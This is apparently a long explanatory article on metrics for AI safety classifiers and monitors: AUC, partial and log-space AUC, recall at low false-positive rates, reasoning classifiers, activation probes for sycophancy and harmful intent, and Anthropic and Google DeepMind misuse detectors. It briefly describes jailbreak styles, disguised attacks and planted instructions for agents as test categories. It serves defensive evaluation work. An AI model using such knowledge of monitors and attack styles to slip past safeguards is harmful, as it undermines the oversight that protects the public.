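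In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) agree that this derivation is correct. They reply that if the threshold is independent of the costs, one fixed threshold gives the lowest expected cost, so an operator has no reason to draw thresholds at random.

### Who would choose a threshold this way?

An operator who used a random request's score as the threshold would flag half of all traffic on average, and no one would run either detector this way. With one harmful request in 10,000, A would make about 499,941 errors per million requests on average and B about 499,920, which is 21 fewer.

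Defenders of the AUC largely agree. In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri write that such a complete lack of information "will hardly ever be the case" and suggest this rule for worst-case estimates. They also found a more purposeful rule that leads to the AUC when every cost ratio is equally likely. The operator learns the costs before setting the threshold, then flags a share of cases equal to the miss's share of the combined cost, 1 − c. This second rule uses only the order of the scores, so it suits a model that ranks cases reliably but gives unreliable probabilities.

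This rule is also extreme when harms are rare. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the rule flags 99.9% of requests. A variant that accounts for the base rate is more sensible, but in our example it would run A at a TPR of about 18% and an FPR of 0.3%. The misses and false alarms together would be as bad as about 85 misses per million requests, compared with 50 at A's corner.

Which model is better can depend on how the operator sets the threshold. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) compares a naive Bayes model with an AUC of 0.79 to a decision tree with an AUC of 0.67. The table gives the models' expected costs when every cost ratio is equally likely. The last row comes from the same researchers' later work on this example.

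| How the operator sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the probability that the costs call for | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By flagging a share equal to 1 − c | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| At the best threshold for each cost ratio | 0.095 | 0.209 |

The naive Bayes model ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities. An operator who treats its scores as accurate probabilities would do better with the tree, despite the tree's lower AUC. H wouldn't reveal this problem either, because it assumes the best thresholds, as in the last row. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) describes a related measure that also penalises inaccurate probabilities, and shows that when the probabilities are correct, H is a rescaled version of that measure's expected value.

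A review team with fixed capacity is the most realistic case in which the threshold doesn't follow from costs. If the team can examine 1% of requests, the threshold is set so that 1% of requests score above it. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) accept that the AUC is coherent here, because the evaluator can use the same distribution of capacities for every detector. If every capacity from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the average share of harmful requests caught is p/2 + (1 − p) × AUC, where p is the share of requests that are harmful. When one request in 10,000 is harmful, this average is almost equal to the AUC.

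But few teams face that range of possibilities, and A is the better detector for any team that can review less than about 7% of requests. A team that knows its capacity can read the result from the curve and doesn't need an average. If it knows only that its capacity will be small, an average over all capacities is misleading. Hand and Anagnostopoulos give the example of screening for Stoneman syndrome, which affects about one person in two million, so no one would want to call 90% of the population back for further tests.

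### Ranking instead of loss

A separate defence is that the AUC is meant to measure how well a detector ranks cases, not loss. It is the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, which involves no costs or threshold. Flach and colleagues call this reading "undoubtedly" independent of the model, and *One Curve, Different Weights* agrees that the AUC weights every model the same way when used as a ranking measure. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept it as a valid measure of how well the scores separate the two classes. Researchers often want to know this early on, when they are checking whether the scores carry any useful information.

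Requests don't usually arrive in pairs with one known to be harmful and the other harmless, so an operator has to decide about each request separately. The AUC gives a pair near the bottom of the ranking as much weight as one near the top, where the operator might put a threshold.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos also showed that the incoherence doesn't depend on costs. If every score is an accurate probability, the AUC is a rescaled average of the share of cases classified correctly over a range of probability thresholds, but the weights on those thresholds still differ between classifiers. An evaluator who compares them by AUC would in effect treat a threshold of 0.9 as likely with one classifier and unlikely with another.

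### What to hold fixed

Hand points out that, except in special cases, averaging two classifiers over the same distribution of false positive rates means averaging them over different distributions of costs, and vice versa. Hand fixes the distribution of costs because the problem determines the costs, whereas the operator chooses the false positive rate. Flach and colleagues instead fix the probability that each position in the ranking is used as the threshold.

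Both sides accept that any average over thresholds carries a weighting, even if undeclared. Hand admits that his default, Beta(2,2), is partly arbitrary, but considers this less serious than using different weights for different classifiers. Flach and colleagues respond that Beta(2,2) is no less arbitrary than a uniform distribution. They note that with a uniform distribution, H is closely related to an older measure, the area under a plot of lowest cost against cost ratio.

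Evaluators can also state their weights outright, as Google DeepMind did for its misuse classifiers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues agree that the distribution should fit the application, and they consider plots over a range of conditions more informative than any single average. For A and B, a plot of cost against cost ratio would show that the better choice changes when one miss counts as much as about 3,000 false alarms. An operator could use that figure without specifying a full distribution of costs.

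## Safety classifiers that reason before they answer

Researchers who build safety classifiers often report accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right at one threshold, usually a score of 0.5. That threshold is a single point on the ROC curve, and an operator may have good reason to choose another. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compares language models that write out their reasoning before classifying a text with the same models answering at once. Reasoning made one safety classifier more accurate, but at a false positive rate of 1%, that classifier caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

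### The same model in two modes

The study covers two tasks. In the first, which uses nine test sets from public benchmarks, the model decides whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply is harmful. In the second, which uses six data sets, it decides whether an answer is a hallucination, meaning that it contradicts or goes beyond a document supplied with the question.

Chegini and colleagues tested eight models without further training. Five were general-purpose Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and three were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They also tested models trained for each task. For safety, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples with written reasoning. For hallucinations, they used two existing detectors, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B.

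The score comes from the model's next-word probabilities. The researchers stop the text just before the label, read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe", and rescale them to add up to one. A model that reasons first has already written its argument by that point. A threshold of 0.5 picks the more likely label.

### What accuracy conceals

These are the averages for the trained safety classifier and for Lynx-8B, weighted by the size of each data set:

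| | Safety, with reasoning | Safety, without | Hallucinations, with reasoning | Hallucinations, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 32.2% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

For Lynx-8B, reasoning moves ahead somewhere between false positive rates of 3% and 5%, and it leads by six points at 15%. The published figures for the safety classifier stop at 5%, where reasoning is still 17 points behind on average and ahead on only two of the nine test sets.

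For operators who need few false alarms, the safety classifier's AUC points to the better mode, while its accuracy is misleading. For Lynx-8B, both accuracy and the AUC favour reasoning, but reasoning is the worse mode for an operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%.

The study includes 19 model-task pairs. Average recall at 1% FPR is higher without reasoning in all 19, though sometimes by only a point or two. Accuracy is higher without reasoning in just 3 pairs, and AUC in 10.

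Results on OpenAI's moderation test set help to explain the gap. The trained safety classifier's accuracy on this set is 81.4% with reasoning and 66.6% without. Yet its AUC is higher without reasoning (0.950 against 0.921), as is its recall at false positive rates (FPRs) of 1%, 3% and 5%. The published rates imply that about 31% of the texts are harmful. Given that share, setting both thresholds to an FPR of 5% would make accuracy about 89% without reasoning and 83% with it. Without reasoning, the classifier still ranks the texts well, but a threshold of 0.5 does a poor job of separating harmful texts from harmless ones.

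At that default threshold, the trained classifier with reasoning wrongly flags 15.3% of harmless texts on average. A chatbot that blocked that many harmless requests would lose users, so the operator would have to raise the threshold, which would lower recall from 76.9% towards the figures in the table.

Even the gain in accuracy may depend on the model and the training. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a smaller Llama model on the same collection of examples, once with the written reasoning and once with only the labels. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

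### How errors become confident

When the trained safety classifier reasons before it answers, most of its scores fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, including its scores for texts it misclassifies. Without reasoning, more of its scores fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tend to be less confident.

To see where the confidence comes from, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each successive token (a word or part of a word) and asked the model for its label at that point. In one example, the model gave a harmless request a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. Averaged over all the false alarms, the probability of the wrong label rose steadily to near certainty.

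Some of that climb comes from selection. The averages include only harmless cases that ended above 0.5, so a case that started low must have risen to be counted. But selection doesn't explain why the scores went so far past 0.5. Na also found signs that the model often settles on a verdict early. When Na had a reasoning classifier write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. The two findings are compatible if reasoning usually doesn't change the verdict but raises the model's confidence in it.

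Other work on language models as judges fits this account. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that written reasoning often narrows the distribution of a judge's scores. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that the reasoning already commits the judge to a verdict, so the verdict's probability mostly reflects how well it matches that reasoning. A reasoning model that has just written "this request is clearly dangerous" will almost certainly write "Unsafe" next, even if the request is safe.

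Classifiers that answer without reasoning first also make confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted wrong decisions made with more than 90% confidence and found many from some of the strongest of these classifiers, such as Qwen3Guard.

### Ties at the top of the scale

Pushing every score towards 0 or 1 leaves the ROC curve unchanged if the texts stay in the same order. Recall at a low false positive rate falls when harmless texts move above harmful ones near the top of the ranking, or when many texts end up with the same score.

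Suppose a classifier assigns the maximum score of 1 to 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. A threshold of 1 gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, and any stricter threshold flags nothing. No threshold gives an FPR between 0 and 5%, so recall at an FPR cap of 1% is zero. An operator could still flag a random fifth of the tied requests, which would catch 12% of the harmful ones at an FPR of 1%. Zero recall can therefore result from scores that are too coarse, even when the classifier has identified many of the harmful requests.

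When the trained safety classifier reasons before answering, its recall at 1% FPR is zero on two test sets, HarmBench and XSTest. Without reasoning, it is 21.2% and 78.2%, respectively. On XSTest with reasoning, recall is still only 2.6% at 5% FPR, but it is 97.4% at the default threshold, where the FPR is 17.9%. Almost all of the curve's rise is between those two points, as it would be if most of the harmful replies had nearly the same score. The AUC is 0.894, even though the classifier misses nearly all harmful replies when the FPR is 5% or lower.

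Chegini and colleagues don't report how many scores were equal, but ties can't fully explain the result on XSTest. The percentages fit a set of 78 harmful replies. Catching the first means flagging more than 1% of the harmless replies, and catching a second means flagging more than 3%. A few harmless replies must therefore score at least as high as nearly all the harmful ones. The figure is also fragile on test sets this small, since a 1% cap on XSTest allows only about three false alarms.

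The effect of coarse scores is easier to see in another of their experiments, in which they asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This table gives the average recall at 1% FPR on the safety test sets, all with the same prompt:

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

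The label's probability and the model's stated confidence rank the texts similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. But stated confidence takes only a few distinct values, and Chegini and colleagues think this is why it does badly under a strict cap. On XSTest without reasoning, recall was 94.9% with the label's probability and zero with stated confidence. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that an AUC computed from yes-or-no answers, which are coarser still, is mathematically valid but has many ties and discards most of the ranking information.

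### Averaging the two scores

Chegini and colleagues also ran each model with and without reasoning and averaged the two scores with equal weight. This can separate tied texts. If two texts both score 1 with reasoning but 0.9 and 0.4 without it, their averages are 0.95 and 0.70, and a threshold can fall between them.

The average did best on CovidQA, a hallucination data set where reasoning already helped. There, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of hallucinations at an FPR of 1% without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% with the averaged score. Averaging uses both scores on every case, unlike the convex hull method, which picks one detector at random for each case. Averaging therefore produces a new curve that can rise above both of the old ones.

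The safety results are less striking. Chegini and colleagues published averaged scores for five of the untrained models:

| Model | Recall at 1% FPR, with reasoning | Without | Averaged | Accuracy, with reasoning | Without | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% | 65.8% | 54.5% | 67.2% |
| Llama 8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% | 77.7% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% | 78.9% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
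| Qwen 14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% | 81.9% | 79.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% | 81.8% | 80.5% | 82.2% |

The averaged score recovers most of the recall lost to reasoning, and its accuracy is always within about a point of the better mode. For Qwen 32B, however, its recall at a 1% false positive rate is still three points lower than the model's without reasoning. An operator with a firm 1% cap who used the average would pay for two runs of that model, one of them with long reasoning, and catch less harm than with a single run without reasoning. The published results don't include an average for the trained safety classifier, which lost the most recall to reasoning.

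Another, simpler remedy was to tell the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false positive rate. Overall, the models still did better at that rate without reasoning.

### A signal that the threshold hid

Accuracy can also make a system look worse than it is. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Earlier tests found that such oracles did little better than chance at detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

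Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced much of this failure to the threshold for answering "Yes". Oracles built on Qwen models often answered "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. But its score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" was usually higher when the right answer was "Yes", and ranking the cases by that difference gave an AUC of 0.83.

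Under the bell-curve model from the colonography example, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to about 75% accuracy at the best threshold if half the cases are positive. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might have given up on an oracle that held useful information. Bauer and colleagues recommend the AUC as the default for yes-or-no questions, partly because it changes less when they reword the question.

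That advice is sensible for finding out whether a signal exists, but it doesn't make the oracle ready for use. Someone who asks one question and reads the answer will still get "No". Under the same bell-curve model, recall is only about 16% at an FPR of 1%, so the oracle would be a weak detector even with a well-chosen threshold.

*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) recommends counting how often a model gives each answer before concluding from near-chance accuracy that it lacks an ability. If nearly all the answers are the same, a small correction to the scores, fitted on unlabeled examples, can show whether the model has the ability.

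### Choosing a mode

For the trained safety classifier, answering without reasoning is the better choice at any FPR up to 5%. Reasoning performs worse on average throughout that range, and it is slower and costs more to run.

Lynx-8B's curves with and without reasoning cross, so choosing between them requires weighing missed hallucinations against false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are hallucinations. Without reasoning, at an FPR of 1%, Lynx-8B catches about 46 of them and raises 9 false alarms. With reasoning, at an FPR of 5%, it catches about 60 and raises 45. The 14 extra catches come with 36 extra false alarms, or about 2.6 each. If only 10 of every 1,000 answers are hallucinations, each extra catch brings about 28 extra false alarms.

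In many systems, a false alarm makes the model rewrite its answer, which wastes computing time and keeps the user waiting. A medical service might accept 28 unnecessary rewrites to stop one invented answer, but a film recommendation service probably wouldn't. These rates are averages over six data sets, and the rates on a single data set can be far from the average, as they are on CovidQA, so an operator should measure both modes on its own traffic before choosing.

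## Measuring only the region of few false alarms

The true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% is the right number for an operator whose limit is exactly 1%. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discussed this kind of measure for medical tests and showed how to put confidence limits on it. But this measure uses a single point on the curve, and evaluators often know only that the limit will be low. They can instead average the TPR over a range of low FPRs, but then they have to choose the range and how much each part of it should count.

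### The partial AUC

*Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve* (McClish, 1989) showed how to calculate the partial AUC, the area under a chosen part of the ROC curve, and how to estimate its sampling error. Both methods are for scores that follow bell curves.

The ranking of two detectors can depend on the range of FPRs chosen. For detectors A and B from the first section, the areas between FPRs of 0 and 0.1 are 0.0586 and 0.0450, so A ranks higher. Extending the range to 0.2 changes the areas to 0.1243 and 0.1356, and B then ranks higher. The order changes when the upper limit is about 0.153, although the curves cross at an FPR of 0.069.

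These raw areas are hard to interpret because even a perfect detector can't score more than the width of the range. McClish therefore proposed a standardised form, which MedCalc, a statistics program, documents as

standardised partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (area − minimum)/(maximum − minimum))

For a range from 0 to u, the minimum is u²/2, the area under the diagonal, and the maximum is u, the area for a perfect detector. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, as with the ordinary AUC.

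For the range up to 0.1, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.71. For the range up to 0.2, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.82. Standardising never changes which detector scores higher over a given range, because it applies the same linear formula to both areas. It also doesn't make scores from different ranges comparable, as B's rise from 0.71 to 0.82 shows.

McClish (1990), in *Determining a Range of False-positive Rates for Which ROC Curves Differ*, avoided choosing a range by comparing two tests' TPRs directly and reporting the FPRs at which they differ. For A and B, this would show that A is better below an FPR of about 7% and B is better above it, which is more useful to an operator than either area.

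### Anthropic's search for cheaper classifiers

Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers that screen for attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction. Running a separate classifier can add substantial computation, about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku guards Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that reuse computation the guarded model has already done. Some were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Others were copies of the model with only the last layer or layers retrained.

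The training data were about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. Around 4,000 were dangerous biology questions disguised with ciphers, other languages or jailbreak templates, and the other 2,500 came from people trying to break an earlier set of classifiers. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, which contains many prompts that only look harmful.

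The researchers ranked the classifiers by log-space AUC, which is the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates (FPRs) of 0.001 and 0.1, with the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale. They focused on low FPRs because performance there determines whether a classifier is usable in production. They considered the ordinary AUC unreliable for this purpose and the true positive rate at a single FPR too noisy.

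By this measure, retraining a single layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the guarded model. The one-layer version would use roughly 4%, though Anthropic gives only illustrative figures for its own methods. The two best probes performed better than a separate classifier using 2% and worse than one using 9%. One of these probes keeps a running average of its scores as it reads the prompt and takes the highest value the average reaches, which requires almost no extra compute. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. In a long prompt, a short dangerous passage has little effect on such an average.

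Loss on held-out training data, a more familiar measure, would have been a poor guide to test performance here. It was much higher for the partly retrained models than for separate classifiers that did equally well on the test set.

Cunningham and colleagues also used the classifiers that need little compute as a first stage that passes only suspicious prompts to the classifier that needs the most. This cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing the log-space AUC. None of the classifiers had been tested against attackers trying to defeat them specifically, so a good score on this fixed test set may not carry over to real attacks.

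### What a logarithmic axis weighs

On a logarithmic axis, the distance from 0.001 to 0.01 is the same as the distance from 0.01 to 0.1. If x is the natural logarithm of the FPR, f, then a small step dx equals df/f. The average TPR along the axis is therefore

log-space AUC = (1/ln 100) × ∫ TPR(f)/f df, for f from 0.001 to 0.1

Dividing by ln 100, the width of the range in log space, gives a perfect detector a score of 1. The weight at an FPR of f is proportional to 1/f, so a small interval near 0.001 counts about 100 times as much as one of equal width near 0.1. The log-space AUC gives half its weight to FPRs above 0.01, whereas an ordinary partial AUC over the same range would give them 91%.

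A's TPR is 60f up to its corner, so the integral over that stretch is 60 × 0.009 = 0.54. The stretch from 0.01 to 0.1 adds about 1.41. Dividing the total by ln 100, or 4.61, gives A a score of 0.42. B's TPR is 9f over the whole range, so its score is 9 × 0.099/4.61, or 0.19. Random guessing scores about 0.02, so these scores can't be read like ordinary AUCs.

Other measures stretch the left side of the axis less. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, describe the concentrated ROC curve, which replaces f with (1 − e^(−αf))/(1 − e^(−α)). With α set to 7, half of the new axis covers FPRs below about 0.1. That sounds like a strong emphasis on few false alarms, but it still puts B slightly ahead:

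| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.795 | 0.900 |
| Standardised partial AUC, FPR 0 to 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Concentrated ROC area, α = 7 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Standardised partial AUC, FPR 0 to 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Log-space AUC, FPR 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 0.60 | 0.09 |

We therefore know little about a "low-FPR" measure until we know its weights. The log-space AUC also needs a lower limit on the FPR, because a logarithmic axis never reaches zero. Hand's objection about shifting cost ratios applies to it too. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, B's curve corresponds to treating a miss as being as bad as 1,111 false alarms across the whole range. A's curve corresponds to 167 false alarms over half of the range and 24,700 over the other half.

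*PSA*, a forum post for alignment researchers, recommends reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, and plotting the ROC curve with both axes logarithmic. The three TPRs are 6%, 60% and 62% for A, and 0.9%, 9% and 45% for B. Reporting these three figures takes little more space than reporting an area, and readers can decide how much weight to give each one.

### When a high AUC hides a large difference

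Probes for dangerous requests often have AUCs close to 1, where a small rise in AUC can accompany a much larger gain in recall at low false-positive rates. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a probe that looks for evidence in several parts of the text, to reduce false alarms when a harmless conversation contains a few alarming biological terms. On two biology test sets, the probe raised the average AUC only from 97.4% to 98.2%, but it improved recall at a false-positive rate of 1% by about 36% and the log-space AUC by about 17%.

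He and colleagues found that the log-space AUC closely tracked recall at 1% FPR. This is unsurprising, since 1% is the midpoint between 0.1% and 10% on a log scale.

The same probe also scored very differently on the two test sets. One set combined attacks on Anthropic's classifiers with harmless everyday chats, while the other consisted of conversations about biology, some harmful and some not. An existing probe had a log-space AUC of 93% on the first and 20% on the second. Its ordinary AUC averaged 95.8% over the two, so it was at least 91.6% on the second. An evaluator who saw only the ordinary AUC would not have known how badly the probe did at low FPRs on the second set.

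AUC and recall can even move in opposite directions. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how to train a probe when examples of bad behaviour are scarce. They compared training on a few positives and many negatives with training on equal numbers of each. The table gives the average change from adding the extra negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUCs and 1 to 10 positive examples:

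| Test set | Change in AUC | Change in recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam) | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| MASK (dishonest answers) | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Text messages (spam) | +0.012 | −0.031 |

The probes in the last row were trained on emails and tested on text messages. The extra negatives slightly raised AUC but lowered recall. Both changes are small, and Tyagi and Heimersheim call the result inconclusive. In the first two rows, where the method helps most also depends on the metric.

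### From a ranking to an alarm

An operator has to fix the threshold before seeing the cases it will apply to. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examined how much of a probe's apparent quality remains under this constraint. Gao chose each threshold using a separate set of harmless cases, so that the true FPR would be within a stated limit with 95% confidence.

One monitor combined a probe with features of the text to recognise high-stakes requests. It had an AUC of 0.957, but at a certified limit of 5% on the false positive rate (FPR) it caught only 64% of them. Part of this gap arose because Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold and had to place it at the highest of their scores. The actual FPR on the test set was 0.66%, far below the limit. With the threshold for a 10% limit, the monitor caught 74% at an actual FPR of 2.3%, so it would have caught at least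 74% at a true FPR of 5%.

Too few harmless cases can thus make a good monitor look weak, or make it impossible to certify any threshold. Another of Gao's probes, which predicted whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task, had an AUC of 0.874, but no threshold could be certified at 5% or 10% because there were only 23 independent harmless cases.

A different problem arose with AI agents that had read a planted malicious instruction. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe run set off the monitor. If each safe run independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten of them have a 40% chance of at least one. A probe with an AUC of 0.922 on single runs detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe run when its threshold was set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases. The main probe's threshold was set for a 10% limit but gave false alarms in 18.7% of cases,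 which suggests that the cases used to set it differed from those in the test. An operator who runs each task only once would need a different threshold. The test also had two fewer positive cases than Gao had planned.

Gao also trained a monitor to maximise its partial AUC up to an FPR of 10%. The monitor predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Its full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. In a version aimed at the 5% limit, recall fell from 72% to 57%. Gao had seen the test results before trying the first version, so its success is only suggestive.

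### How many harmless cases are enough?

With 1,000 harmless test cases, a measured FPR of 0.1% corresponds to a single false alarm. If a threshold's true FPR is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms is 37%, and the chance of seeing two or more is 26%. One false alarm in 1,000 cases gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 0.003% to 0.56%.

Gao's rule gives the smallest number of independent harmless cases that can certify a limit of α with 95% confidence:

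n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α)

| FPR limit | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

These are minimums. With exactly that many, the threshold has to sit at the highest score of any harmless case, which may be so high that the detector catches very little. Near-copies of the same prompt don't count as independent cases.

Averaging over a range reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 harmless cases, the part of the curve between the first and second false alarms covers FPRs from 0.001 to 0.002, which is 15% of the logarithmic axis from 0.001 to 0.1. One unusual harmless prompt can therefore noticeably change the log-space AUC. The ordinary AUC gives the same part of the curve 0.1% of its weight. In *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve*, Ma, Bandos and Gur (2015) cite a perceived loss of statistical efficiency as one reason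 medical researchers don't use the partial AUC more often.

### From the test set to live traffic

Even a range that starts at 0.1% may not go low enough. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its 2026 system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. The newer system's rate is half the lowest FPR in the 2025 study's range.

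*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind that figure, describes it as the share of all queries flagged in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real traffic without blocking it. The share includes any harmful queries, but these are probably too rare to affect it much.

However, an FPR on a test set isn't directly comparable to a refusal rate in production. The 2025 test set was deliberately filled with harmless prompts that look dangerous, so its creators expected far more false alarms on it than on ordinary traffic. A threshold that flags 1% of those prompts might flag well under 0.1% of real queries. The range from 0.1% to 10% may therefore include the production setting after all, but we can't tell from the test set alone.

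The 2026 paper sets thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, which is closer to normal use. Even so, two systems that each refused 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Systems with equal rates on WildChat can also affect some users differently. With both thresholds set to 0.1%, a probe stopped nearly as many attacks as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific requests, which a biologist would notice.

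The production system also has more than one operating point. A probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier, and the system refuses those queries only if the combined score is high enough. Higher false-alarm rates matter more for a first stage. If it could pass on 10% of harmless requests, B would pass on 90% of the harmful ones and A only 64%.

Cunningham and colleagues judged the complete system by having people try to break it. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous version. At the previous version's rate, we would expect about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is only weak evidence of an improvement. Rare misses are as hard to estimate from small counts as rare false alarms are.

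### Precision as an alternative

Some researchers would replace the ROC curve with the precision-recall curve instead of cutting or stretching it. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people reading an ROC plot tend to wrongly infer from a low FPR that most alerts are correct. In their example, precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33 when positives drop from half the cases to a quarter, while accuracy and the point on the ROC curve stay the same. Precision is more useful than FPR to a reviewer who has to read every alert.

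Their argument is stronger for the precision-recall plot than for the area under it, because the area's baseline changes with the proportion of positive cases. A useless classifier scores 0.5 when half the cases are positive and 0.09 when there are ten negatives for each positive.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim they reject, that the area under the precision-recall curve is better whenever positives are rare. They found 424 papers that made it. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. A common mistake was to cite work showing that the curve is informative as if it had recommended the area under it.

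The precision-recall area divides each FPR by the share of cases flagged, so its emphasis on false alarms among the highest scores depends on the test set. When one request in 10,000 is harmful, A flags about 1% of requests at its corner, so its FPR there is multiplied by about 99. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless requests, A flags 30.5% at its corner, and the factor is only 3.3. Average precision therefore put A first at the realistic base rate and B first on the even test set. The log-space AUC would put A first on both.

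The dependence on base rates also causes trouble when the monitored model changes. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post about monitors that read a model's written reasoning, explains why one group of researchers rejected F1, which is partly based on precision. If a model misbehaves less often, precision falls even if the monitor is just as good at telling bad behaviour from good. The post favours the g-mean, the square root of TPR × (1 − FPR). The g-mean doesn't depend on the base rate, but it doesn't solve the problem of false alarms, since at their corners A scores 0.77 and B 0.90.

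McDermott and colleagues also object to the precision-recall area on grounds of fairness. They simulated two groups, with positives making up 5% of one and 1% of the other, and repeatedly chose the changes to a model's scores that most improved the precision-recall area. The ranking improved mainly within the 5% group, and in one version of the experiment it got worse within the 1% group. When they chose changes by the ordinary AUC, both groups improved together. The effect was mild on real data and clearest where the groups' base rates differed most.

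They would still use the precision-recall area where false alarms are very costly and fairness between groups isn't a concern, such as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. A safety filter with a strict limit on false alarms is similar in that only the highest scores lead to a refusal. But missing a request for help with a biological weapon could be far worse than passing over a promising molecule, and the precision-recall area can't be adjusted for how harmful a miss is.

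## Declared error weights in Google's misuse probes

Evaluators can also state how much each kind of error counts. In January 2026 Google DeepMind published a comparison of detectors for requests to Gemini, its language model, for help with cyberattacks. The researchers ran each detector at a single threshold and combined its error rates into a weighted average. They gave missed attacks a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2, and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50.

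By this measure, the best of 16 detectors is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify each request, with a weighted error of 2.04%. Under the researchers' earlier weights of 1, 2 and 50, Flash ranks eighth of 15 at 1.32%, and a probe ranks first at 0.87%.

### The test sets

The average covers nine test sets:

| Test set | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | false alarms | 50 |
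| Ordinary long requests | false alarms | 50 |
| Short security questions | false alarms | 2 |
| Security conversations over several turns | false alarms | 2 |
| Short attacks | misses | 5 |
| Long attacks | misses | 5 |
| Attacks over several turns | misses | 5 |
| Known jailbreaks | misses | 5 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | misses | 5 |

The harmless security questions resemble attacks. One asks how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. The long requests attach whole software repositories to a coding question and average more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks put a harmful request before, after or inside similar code. For the last set, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each attack in a story, and another model checked that the resulting answer was still harmful.

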